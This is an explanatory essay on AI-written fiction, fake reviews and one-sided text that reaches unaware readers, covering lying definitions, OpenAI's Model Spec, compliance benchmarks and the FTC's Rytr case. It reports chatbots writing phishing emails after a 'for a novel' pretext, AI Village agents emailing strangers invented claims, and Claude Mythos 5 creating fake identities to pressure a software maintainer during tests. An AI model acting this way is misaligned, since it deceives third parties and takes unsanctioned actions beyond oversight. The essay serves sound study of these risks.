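# AI-written fictions and one-sided texts that reach people who do not know what they are

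## How a fiction shared with a model reaches people who do not share it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text on request, and much of what people request is deliberately untrue. Novelists ask for a villain's confession, debating coaches for the case against their own side, and teachers for a forged letter for pupils to practise on. Nobody in these conversations thinks the model is presenting the result as fact. But once the text leaves the conversation, readers may not know it is made up unless someone tells them, so a stranger may take an invented testimonial for a real one.

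The companies that build these models have rules against deceiving people, but make an exception for fiction, role-play and argument on request. It is an open question how far that exception should apply when the eventual reader does not know the text is one of these.

### Why a novelist is not a liar

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. A person must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. A child who denies having homework has therefore lied even if her mother doesn't believe her. A statement that happens to be true can also be a lie if the speaker believes it is false.

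A novelist meets the first three conditions on nearly every page but not the fourth, because she does not intend anyone to believe that the murder she describes took place. An actor who says on stage that he is dying does not meet it either, because he does not intend the audience to believe him. The lack of this intention excuses them both, and the word "novel" on the cover only helps readers recognize that the novelist lacks it. In a case from the encyclopedia, a writer tells a "fiction lie" by publishing an invented story in the hope that readers will take it for a thinly disguised true one. Some philosophers do not count this as lying, on the ground that nobody asserts anything in a novel, but they do not deny that the writer intended to deceive.

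Deception is broader than lying. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which Ellin, a philosopher, says deception includes misleading truths, actions that convey a false impression, and deliberately withheld information. He adds that deception can be inadvertent, so a reader can be deceived even if no one lied.

A flat rule against false statements would stop a language model from writing a fictional villain, the wrong answers for a multiple-choice test or a speech for the side its user opposes, so developers write an exception. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sets out the behaviour it intends for the model in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. Its item on truthfulness, as quoted in the newsletter essay *Model Integrity and Character*, is that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". The word "sincerely" exempts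 what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes as playing devil's advocate or another character.

The *user* is the person who asks the model for a text. The *frame* is the shared understanding that the text is fiction, role-play or advocacy and not the speaker's sincere claim. A *performative falsehood* is a false statement that a model makes inside a frame and that neither the user nor the model treats as the model's own claim. The *exemption* is the exception for performative falsehoods in a rule against AI deception.

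### One review, three requests

Suppose someone asks a model for a hotel review and gets these eighty words:

> We stayed three nights at the Vantry in March and did not want to leave. Our room looked over the harbour, the bed was the best we have slept in for years, and the woman at the front desk remembered our daughter's name from the first morning. Breakfast ran until eleven, with fresh bread and decent coffee. The lift is slow and the street gets noisy on Fridays, but neither spoiled our stay. We have already booked a week in September.

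Suppose too that the Vantry is a real hotel, that the person asking has never stayed there, and that the daughter and the booking for September are made up.

Three users each ask a model for a fake guest review of a hotel called the Vantry, and the model gives them all the same text. The first is writing a novel about a hotel manager who fakes his own reviews. The second teaches a class on spotting fakes and will print the review on a sheet with nineteen others, some of them genuine. The third owns the Vantry and tells the model he will post the review on a booking site tonight. No user deceives the model or is deceived by it, since even the hotel owner is truthful about what he wants. Both sides know that no guest wrote the review, so each conversation has a frame.

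A second exchange takes place later, when someone reads the text, and the model usually has no part in it. The novel's reader can tell from the cover and the surrounding chapter that the review is fictional. The pupils know that the sheet mixes real reviews with invented ones. One of them may well believe for ten minutes that the lift is slow, but she has agreed to a game in which that happens, and the teacher ends it by reading out the answers. The traveller on the booking site sees the review among other reviews, with nothing to show that it is invented.

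The hotel owner lies to her, on the traditional definition of lying. A person can lie to a general audience, as in an advertisement, and can lie through an intermediary that is not a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone typing false answers into a cash machine. The model's part is harder to classify because it supplied the false sentences to the owner, who believed none of them.

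The traveller is a *third party*, meaning anyone who reads the output or feels its effects without having taken part in the exchange that set the frame. The guesthouse across the harbour that loses her booking is also a third party, even if nobody there reads the output. If the exemption depends only on the conversation between user and model, it covers the hotel owner as fully as the novelist, and a developer who wants to stop the owner has to rely on another rule, such as one against fraud. The exemption would not cover the owner under the all-audience rule, a proposal to grant it only where every affected audience recognises the frame.

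Most users are less candid than the hotel owner, and a frame rarely disappears as neatly as his did. A frame can disappear in five ways.

### The user publishes the text without it

The owner copies the review and leaves out the rest of the conversation. *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?* (NPR Illinois, 2025) describes a similar omission by a man who made YouTube videos. He began with AI-generated parodies of Hallmark romances, each labelled as AI parody, and the most popular drew perhaps 20 views. He then switched to true crime, dropped the label, and filled a channel with more than 150 videos about crimes that had never happened. Almost 2 million people watched one about the murder of an estate agent near Denver. According to Futurism's summary of his interview with the news site 404 Media, ChatGPT generated about half of the scripts and he wrote the rest.

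His evidence that the label kept viewers away is weak. He changed the genre and the label at the same time, and he concedes that his early tools were limited. The two reports also differ on how badly the parodies did; Futurism reports a little over 100 views each. Even so, he was making a living from the unlabelled videos, and he was the person best placed to label them. YouTube could also have added a label. It eventually deleted the channel, but told NPR that it did so under its policy on child sexual exploitation, not because of the pretence. The creator disputes that ground.

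Viewers believed that a man had died. Some wrote to *The Denver Post* to complain that it had missed the story, and a reporter there had to call her law enforcement sources to make sure it had not. Charlie Shunick, an advocate for missing people whose sister was abducted and murdered in 2012, told NPR that it is already hard to get the press or the police to respond about a real cold case. The videos can affect her and the families she speaks for even if they have never watched one.

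A request can reveal a plan to publish only if the user has already made one. The hotel owner names the booking site in his request, which gives the model enough information to refuse. But if a novelist asks for the review in March and decides to post it in June because a friend has bought the Vantry, nothing in the March conversation shows that she will. The model could add a line marking the text as invented, but she could delete it in seconds.

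### The user made up the frame

Now let the hotel owner be less candid and say that he is writing a novel. His request becomes identical to the novelist's.

The Reuters investigation *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, republished by Carrier Management (2025), tried this kind of cover story with scam emails. Six major chatbots mostly refused when reporters made it plain that the aim was to defraud old people, but all six wrote the emails after mild coaxing or a simple pretext, such as a novel or a research project. In one session, Meta AI refused twice, then gave way when the reporter repeated that the email was for a novel. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, later clicked on the link in one of the resulting emails.

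Gan was one of 108 older people who had volunteered for a study, and none of them lost any money. About 11 percent clicked. Reuters had picked the nine emails it judged likeliest to work out of several dozen, which may have raised that figure, and the study was too small to rank the chatbots. But it shows that an email a model wrote "for a novel" can get a real person to click once somebody has added the link.

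The model has little besides the request to help it judge whether a text is really meant for fiction. Sometimes that is enough. A scam email in a novel doesn't need a slot for a working link, but both of the emails Meta AI wrote for a supposed novelist had one. The hotel review offers no such clue, because a fake review written for a story can be identical to one written to deceive customers. Refusals in the Reuters tests were correspondingly erratic. ChatGPT and Meta AI each refused a supposed novelist, then wrote what he wanted minutes later in a new session. Claude and Gemini consistently refused those particular requests, which is safer for pensioners but less useful to anyone who really is writing a thriller about a scam.

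Only the user knows that there is no novel, and he has good reason to hide this. The remaining chances to catch the falsehood lie with the model, which can refuse or ask what the scene is for, and with the email provider or booking site that carries the text. The text misleads the recipient about the offer and about who is making it. The user has also told the model a falsehood, but the traditional definition of lying does not count this as a lie, because under that definition a person can lie only to someone he believes is a person.

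### The operator knows and the recipient does not

An *operator* is a business or developer that deploys a model and sets its instructions. Suppose the Vantry puts a chat window on its website and instructs the model to answer as Nora, a regular guest. When a visitor asks what it is like to stay there, Nora replies with the eighty words.

The visitor is now the user, since she is the one asking, but she is also a third party, because the operator and the model set up the fiction before she arrived. The invented name does her little harm if the page announces an AI assistant, because people do not assume that a chatbot with a first name is a person. The false testimony harms her by making her believe that somebody slept in that bed and liked it enough to book again. If the page passes Nora off as human, the visitor also wrongly believes that she is talking to a person. A research team can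 take the hotel's role, as one from the University of Zurich did when it put AI-written characters among the members of a Reddit forum.

The model has more evidence here than it did with the false novelist. The operator's instructions show that Nora is invented, and the visitor's question sounds like one from someone choosing a hotel. But the model cannot see the page around the chat window, which may or may not have a notice explaining that Nora is fictional. The operator could add a one-line notice above the window. Without one, the model can tell the visitor in its next sentence, while she is still there to read it. The visitor can only ask whether Nora is real, and she may not think to do so.

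With Nora, the model also moves from *drafting*, where it hands text to a user who decides what to do with it, to *sending*, where it delivers the text to the recipient itself. The hotel owner still had to paste his drafted review into the booking site and could have changed his mind first, whereas Nora's answers go directly to the visitor.

### Someone copies, clips or forwards the text

After the honest novelist's book comes out, a reader who enjoys chapter nine photographs the review and posts the picture without the rest of the page. Someone else types out the text. A year later, a traveller searching for the Vantry finds a warm account of its breakfasts, though nobody involved meant her to believe it.

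Nobody lied to the traveller, either. Under the traditional definition, a speaker can lie only to someone they are addressing. Some philosophers would extend the definition to listeners the speaker knows about. In their example, two criminals know that the FBI is monitoring their phone call and mention a false pick-up time to mislead the agents. But the criminals want the agents to believe them, while the novelist is not trying to make the traveller believe anything. The traveller was deceived inadvertently, in Ellin's sense.

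The Denver murder video comes close to this, because viewers passed it on to the newspaper in good faith. But the video was never presented as fiction, so it is evidence of how readily people forward a fiction they believe, not of a fiction losing that context as it spreads.

In the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI models, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals, one model lost track of what it had invented. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that when OpenAI's o3 lacked a real item, such as an account name, it made up a placeholder and recorded it as one in its notes. When the system compressed those notes, the placeholder tended to survive but the remark that it was a placeholder did not, and o3 then treated the invention as a fact. This happened even though o3 was passing the text only to its later self. Tekofsky's team compared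 the models in the Village and found that o3 did this a lot and that none of the others shared the habit.

A model drafting the novelist's review cannot foresee the photograph, but it can affect how clearly the text itself shows that it is fiction. The novelist loses very little if her manager stops halfway through to wonder whether "decent coffee" is overdoing it. The teacher can't do the same, because her exercise needs a fake that doesn't give itself away. A hint is also much weaker than a statement. The true-crime creator told 404 Media that he gave his characters outlandish names and his plots strange turns to tip viewers off, but Futurism quotes a commenter who took the stepfather's affair as fact and was confident about when it had begun.

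Anyone in the chain who still has the missing line can put it back. The person who photographed the page has it, but the person who typed out the words from the picture may never have known that they came from a novel.

### An agent sends the text itself

An agent is a model that acts as well as writes. It can browse, fill in forms and send mail. If the teacher asks an agent to build a practice booking site for the class and fill it with fake reviews, a settings error could give it the address of the real site instead. The agent would then post the review of the Vantry publicly before anyone had read it.

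In the AI Village, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and most of the messages contained errors or inventions. Heifer International, a charity, had declined the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, but the agents later wrote that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it around the world. Only a few dozen emails reached a person, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. These were not performative falsehoods, since nobody had agreed on any fiction. They show the value of having a model only draft messages, so that a user reads them before they are sent. In one of the two batches, the emails were accurate at first and drifted from the facts after five or ten messages, so a person who read the tenth could have stopped the rest.

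A similar settings error has also occurred in practice. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Evaluators and models both worked from this premise, but it was false because a faulty configuration had left the internet open. In one incident, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise.

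In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, went further during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, created several fake identities, and used them to press the project's maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. Nobody had asked the model to impersonate anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

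AISI wrote in August that it could not yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a "fictional test scenario". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the episode in a simulation from the moment before the attack, adding up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Its stated reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project, which many human programmers have.

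These were security tests in which safeguards were off and the task called for an attack, and Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. Posting hotel reviews is a very different task, but the finding still bears on what a model can infer. An agent that sends text has better evidence about the recipient than a model in any of the other situations, because it can look at the address, the website and the replies. Mythos 5 had that evidence and could state the right conclusion when asked, but did not act on that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on six other models, and five of them also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that real people would be harmed.

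The maintainer's case is also hard to treat as fiction of any sort because a fictional frame has to be shared. The maintainer did not share one, and neither did the evaluators, who had set a puzzle and had not asked for fiction. The only trace of make-believe was in the model's own reasoning, so an exemption for performative falsehoods does not apply. The maintainer could have been led to believe that several real people wanted the change.

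The surest safeguards on an agent apply before it sends anything. An operator can confine it to a test site that no outsider can reach, or require a person's approval for each message. The next safeguard is for the agent to check whether it is on a test site or a live one, and after that the recipient has to be suspicious, as the maintainer was. In the Vantry case, the traveller ends up with the same false belief as if the owner had posted the review himself. The teacher is also mistaken, because she thinks the review is on the practice site.

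## What developers' rules say about people outside the conversation

The traveller who reads the fake review of the Vantry has never talked to the model that wrote it. Whether a developer's rules protect her depends on whom they cover and who may set them aside. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a detailed public answer. It pairs many of its rules with short sample conversations and labels the model's replies as compliant or as violations.

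In the October 2025 version, every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Root rules come first, and no instruction in a conversation can change them. OpenAI's settings for a product come next, followed by the instructions of the developer (OpenAI's word for the operator), those of the user, and finally guidelines that the model may drop if the context hints that it should. Web pages, emails and other material that the model reads have no authority unless someone with authority grants it.

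### A default that users and developers can override

OpenAI writes in its honesty rule, "Do not lie", that by default the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", either by stating something untrue or by deliberately leaving something out. The traveller is a third party, so the default covers her. The default is also broader than the traditional definition of lying, which does not count omissions.

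But the rule has only user-level authority, so OpenAI, the developer or the user can override it with an explicit instruction, though not with a hint. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that truthfulness should not change with the mood of a conversation, and that an explicit instruction keeps any departure from truthfulness "transparent and legible". That is true for the hotel owner who gave the instruction, but not for the traveller, who cannot read it.

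The rule's details also leave out third parties. OpenAI defines a lie by omission as withholding something that would materially change the *user's* understanding of the truth. The model should be forthright with the user about what it knows and does. Unless explicitly instructed, it may not pursue a hidden goal without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", such as the system, developer or user level. A third party has no authority level, so the rule does not require her consent.

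In effect, OpenAI's default rule still protects people outside the conversation from falsehoods the model invents unprompted, but not from those a user requests. For example, the Claude agents in the AI Village falsely told strangers that a charity had validated their tool, though no one had instructed them to. An OpenAI model that did the same would break the rule.

OpenAI asks for extra care when a model acts as an agent. It lists deception, along with hacking, as a high-risk activity that an agent may not carry out unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. It counts sending an email as a side effect, and tells the model to keep disruption low for "non-users" as well as for the user. The model should also assume that its actions have real consequences, even if it is probably in a simulation. That last rule applies to the teacher whose agent has the real booking site's address by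 mistake. But an explicit instruction can override this rule too, and she has told the agent that the site is for practice and that she wants fake reviews on it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two updates to the Spec since October 2025. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither entry mentions a change to the honesty rule, but both mention other small edits without listing them, so some of the wording may have changed.

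### Invented statistics for a satirical article

In one of the honesty rule's examples, a user says he is writing a satirical news article about the economy and asks for made-up government statistics. The model writes a sentence in which the Ministry of Finance reports that unemployment has fallen to 2.3 percent and inflation has dropped by 50 percent. It offers to invent more once it knows what the piece is about. OpenAI marks the reply as compliant, with the comment "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

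That is correct on the traditional definition of lying, because the model does not intend the user to believe the figures. But the rule forbids misleading people as well as lying to them, and it extends to third parties. The comment excuses the model because of what the user expects and leaves out what anyone else will expect.

The omission does little harm in this example, because a satirical article usually makes plain what it is. But the excuse, as OpenAI words it, would also cover a user who wanted the same figures for a news story he meant to pass off as real, because he would not expect them to be true either. It covers the hotel owner for the same reason. Even the satirical article could mislead people if someone copied out the sentence about unemployment, because a rate of 2.3 percent is believable and the sentence attributes it to a ministry.

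Other people who have tried to write such an exception have also based it on the user. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog quotes a proposed rewrite under which a model could say untrue things if the user has a reasonable expectation that it is not reliably telling the truth, and complains that this is too strict because it would rule out fiction. The commenter is worried about the writer who needs the tool and does not mention the eventual reader.

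In another example, OpenAI does expect the model to consider someone other than the user. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the compliant reply is that some people believe in her and some don't. OpenAI marks a flat "no" as a violation, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. The compliant reply is meant to keep the fiction going without saying anything false.

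### Fred and the developer's secret

In the second example, the deceived person is part of the conversation. A developer has built a bot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 and wants Fred to claim not to know or gently deflect if customers ask about this. A customer asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4 and tells it to ignore any instructions about hiding its identity. Fred replies that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI marks this reply as compliant.

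The satirist's excuse does not apply here, because the customer has asked a sincere question and expects a true answer. OpenAI does not invoke it. Its title for the example describes a developer instructing the model to lie to a user, and it justifies the lie on the grounds that Fred followed the chain of command. The developer outranks the customer, so her instruction to tell the truth is overridden.

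Nobody loses much by not knowing which company supplied Fred's model. The same reasoning is more troubling when applied to Nora, the invented guest in the Vantry's chat window. As in Fred's case, the operator has given an explicit instruction and the visitor has asked a sincere question, but the false answer may lead the visitor to spend three nights at a bad hotel. OpenAI has no example like Nora. Other rules might prohibit the false answer, but the honesty rule alone would not, because the hotel has overridden it.

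OpenAI wants its models to argue any side of a question on request. Its examples include a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a good leader. A user who asks for such a piece knows that it is one-sided. In another example, a developer tells the bot to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says no and gives reasons. OpenAI concedes that this user may not know that the developer has switched off the usual neutrality, but generally allows developers to do so. It is stricter about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, where it does not want outside customisation to introduce slants that stop users from forming informed opinions.

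### What OpenAI leaves to its usage policies

In both the Fred example and the affirmative action example, OpenAI refers to its usage policies, the terms on which customers may use its products. The model should do what developers ask "without trying to police the truth", and it must not act as an enforcer of law or morality. But a developer who uses its output to mislead others may be breaking the usage policies. OpenAI says that some forms of intentional deception do break them, and that it may then act against the developer's account. It looks for violations with automated monitoring, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

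Some protection for third parties comes from rules that nobody can override. OpenAI says that its root rules mostly forbid behaviour that could break the law, cause physical harm or contribute to a catastrophe. It also commits to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The candid hotel owner could therefore get a refusal in a country where fake reviews are illegal. This would benefit the traveller, but only because a law covered her case. An essay that one person writes and another signs is often legal, even if its readers would be surprised to learn who wrote it.

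The argument for dividing the work this way starts with how little a model can see. OpenAI writes in a 2026 essay that a model has only the current conversation to go on and "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. A model used through the company's programming interface cannot tell whether there is an end user other than the developer, or what that person will see. A model that tried to protect every eventual reader would have to guess, and it would often misjudge novelists. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and to refuse only when a rule requires it, which helps a thriller writer who needs a convincing scam. Its usage policies let the company act against someone who uses such a text to swindle people, without restricting the writer.

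OpenAI's other argument is about who should decide. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it writes, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Some serious people would rather a company with hundreds of millions of users did not do that. Monitoring can also detect misuse that isn't visible in a single conversation. A request for one hotel review looks innocent, but an account that orders forty in an evening, for hotels in eleven cities, looks suspicious.

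The obvious objection is that closing an account comes too late for the traveller. It stops the next review, but she has already booked, and nothing in the process tells her that the review she read was fake. YouTube also deleted the true-crime channel only after viewers had believed its murders were real. A system that monitors conversations has little more information than the model. It may have the account's history, but it has no access to the booking site, and the owner who claims to be writing a novel gives it the same cover story.

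OpenAI also applies the argument from ignorance to cases it doesn't cover. The argument works for the false novelist, whose request is identical to a real novelist's, but not for the hotel owner who announces that he will post the review tonight, or for Fred, whose instructions state that the customers are not supposed to know. In those two cases the model has all the information it needs, and it complies because the person instructing it has the authority to do so. That may be a defensible choice for a trade secret, but it has to be defended on grounds other than the limits of the model's information.

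A model can also object without refusing. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to an instruction that conflicts with established principles but respects the user's final decision. A model could warn the hotel owner that guests will take the review as genuine. The warning might stop someone who had not thought about that, but this owner already has.

### How closely models follow the rules

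Written rules protect people only if models follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against behaviour documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They broke the documents into 118 statements, such as "Do not lie", and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each, 2,360 in all. GPT-4.1 used scores for how well earlier answers had complied, and aimed to write prompts that made a rule hard to follow. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then judged whether each answer obeyed the relevant statement.

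Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's document 84 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64 percent of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 79 percent for GPT-4.1.) GPT-4.1 did worse than its average on OpenAI's rule against political manipulation, one of the few written for people other than the user. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o followed OpenAI's document more closely than its successor GPT-4.1 did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Anthropic's more closely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

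The prompts were meant to draw out violations as well as good answers, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. The three documents also differ, so Google's model may have faced a harder set of rules or a vaguer one. Compliance is also difficult to judge. Ahmed and colleagues had three people grade 60 answers. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, no pair of graders scored above 0.23, and two of the three pairs were close to 0. The researchers attribute the low scores to most of the answers being compliant, which lowers this measure. The model judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another, but that level of agreement was low.

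Two of their examples show that a compliance score can be a poor measure of harm to outsiders. In the first, a user asks how one would pose as a recruiter to get a named marketing manager to fill in a fake job application. All three models refused, which protected the manager equally, but the rule being tested was OpenAI's instruction to refuse briefly and without preaching. GPT-4.1 passed with a one-line apology, while Claude and Gemini failed because they explained what was wrong with phishing. The second example tested a rule on preventing imminent harm, which called for a disclaimer and generic advice. The models failed because they told a user how to resuscitate a friend who had swallowed water and lost consciousness.

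OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short conversations covering the text-based parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies from 1 to 7, and only 6 and 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, o3 in 80 percent and GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, scored 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe report improvements in honesty among other areas, and attribute a little of the overall gain to changes in the Spec since the older models were trained. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

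The larger problem for the traveller is that a model would get a perfect score by doing what OpenAI's rules require, including deceiving people when a developer has the authority to ask for it. In one of Guo and Wolfe's example conversations, a developer has made a bot that answers only in a single haiku. When a user asks for three to choose from, the right response is one haiku. By the same standard, Fred would presumably fail if he told his customer the truth.

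The test also leaves out the situations where third parties are most exposed. Its prompts are simple everyday requests, so nobody in them pretends to be a novelist, as the Reuters reporters did. It does not cover agents either, although Guo and Wolfe say OpenAI tests those internally with other methods. SpecEval has a similar gap, because it gives its judges a prompt, an answer and a rule, but no information about the person who later reads the answer.

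People outside the companies have had little besides the published rules to judge by. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only three of ten leading developers disclosed which uses of their models they permitted, restricted or prohibited, and two of those three did not say how they enforced the rules. Six months later, 12 of 14 developers disclosed which model behaviours they allowed, but only eight disclosed whether they enforced those rules. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that companies should explain how they get models to follow their published rules and report how well the models do so. For fiction and advocacy, the most useful figure to report separately would be how often a model writes something when the request itself shows that it will mislead someone outside the conversation.

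## Generated product reviews

Readers of a hotel review assume that its writer has been to the hotel, because otherwise it would not be worth reading. When the owner of the Vantry posts an invented one, he misleads the traveller about the beds and about whether a guest wrote the review. Even if every detail were accurate, including the slow lift and the fresh bread, he would still deceive her because no guest reported them.

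Reviews are a hard case for the exemption. People assume that a reviewer has used the product, and once someone posts a made-up review, readers no longer see the context that marked it as invented. Yet many people have honest reasons to ask a model for help with a review, such as customers who liked their hotel but dislike writing.

### How two words become a customer's experience

Rytr, a small American company, sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including ones for emails, blog posts, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes how the review function worked in its *Complaint* against the company. The user picked a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a few words into fields for a name and a title, and received up to three reviews to copy.

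In one session the user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr's software returned a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. In another, the user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection". The software wrote that review in the voice of a roofer who had used the company for over two years and thought its staff were very friendly.

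When a user asks a language model for a product review without supplying details, the model fills in likely ones, because it writes text that resembles what it learned from and real reviews are full of details. It might mention a dog's shedding or say the reviewer is a roofer, even though the user mentioned neither. Shoppers use such details to decide what to buy, so someone whose dog sheds might buy a shampoo because of a sentence that isn't based on any real dog.

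A subscription for unlimited text cost $29 a month. According to the FTC, 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews. Of these, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 24 had generated more than 10,000. One subscriber produced over 83,000 reviews for particular packing and moving services. Another produced more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third generated hundreds for specific businesses, including garage door repair companies in 13 cities, and hundreds more from inputs as vague as "this garage door specialist".

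### The case against the toolmaker

The FTC announced its case against Rytr in September 2024. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, but Rytr itself had not told shoppers anything. The FTC therefore relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for supplying others with the tools of deception.

The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted Hosiery had sold shops clothing with labels that falsely described it as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shopkeepers knew the labels were false. The Court held that the company had still done wrong, because it had given the shops the means to defraud customers who did not know.

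Winsted's defence was that the person who received the falsehood knew what it was, which is very close to the argument for excusing a model that writes the hotel owner's review. The Court did not think this was enough to excuse Winsted. An important difference is that Winsted's labels were false when they left the factory and had no honest use, whereas a writing tool can also produce true reviews.

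The FTC alleged that the "likely only use" of Rytr's review feature was to help subscribers post fake reviews, since it produced unlimited, detailed, genuine-sounding text from almost no input. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, stressed that Rytr did not require customers to enter anything about their experience of a product. The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness, which required showing that the practice was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed. It argued that fake reviews take sales from honest businesses and lead people to waste money, and that shoppers cannot protect themselves because they cannot tell which reviews are fake.

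### The dissents

Two of the five commissioners voted against bringing the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) accepted that a product whose only purpose is deception is illegal, and wrote that he might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool were one. His example was the punch board, which manufacturers made specially for shops to run illegal lotteries. But a customer could use Rytr to draft an honest review and correct the software's mistakes. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use it to break the law, because otherwise the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too.

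He also thought the complaint offered too few facts. It did not allege that anyone had posted a fake review written with the tool, and he argued that the FTC would probably have found at least one if the tool had no other use. He was also concerned about free speech, because he thought the FTC's theory against Rytr could apply to Microsoft Word too.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the difference between a draft and a posted review. The majority had assumed that users copied the text without reading it, but Holyoak asked why Rytr would then offer three versions to compare. She also argued that a draft's invented details about a dog could help a real customer. A customer who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her own dog's shedding has increased and say so, making her review more useful than one she would have written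 alone.

The example is good, but it assumes a customer who has a dog and has used the shampoo. It is hard to imagine 83,000 drafts about moving house all coming from one person's experience. Holyoak concedes in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". But the FTC did not say how many people used the review feature, so the heavy users may have been far outnumbered by people reviewing a single product. The FTC's majority had strong grounds for suspecting particular subscribers, but much weaker grounds for saying that the feature had practically no honest use.

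### The final order and its reversal

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, having withdrawn the feature before the case became public. The commissioners approved the final terms by three votes to two on 16 December 2024. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for at least 20 years from selling or advertising any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating consumer reviews or testimonials.

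Whether that wording applies depends on how a company presents its product. A general writing assistant that produces a review when someone asks would not obviously fall under it. Consumer groups had asked the FTC to require Rytr to restrict its output when a prompt was clearly meant for producing reviews in bulk. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2024) declined, saying the ban was broad enough. It also assured critics in the software industry that it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law. One of those critics, the trade association SIIA, complained in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the case relied on speculative harm.

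A year later the two dissenters' view prevailed. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC had to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then chairman, and Commissioner Mark Meador voted two to nil to cancel the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes this as the FTC's first action under the plan.

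The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts or the FTC have accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory, and finds none of them in the Rytr case:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. Rytr, on this account, made no such material itself; its customers might have used the tool to do so.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's was not, because people could use it to write an editable first draft.
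- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will break the law. The original complaint showed that some customers generated thousands of reviews, but not that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or that anyone had published them.

The new majority also rejected the unfairness charge because, in its view, the complaint had neither shown a likely injury nor weighed the tool's benefits. It reasoned that an order correcting no violation protects nobody, so any burden it puts on AI companies is undue. This conclusion depends entirely on the majority's legal findings, so it gives someone who thinks the original complaint was sound no separate reason to believe the order's burdens outweighed its benefits.

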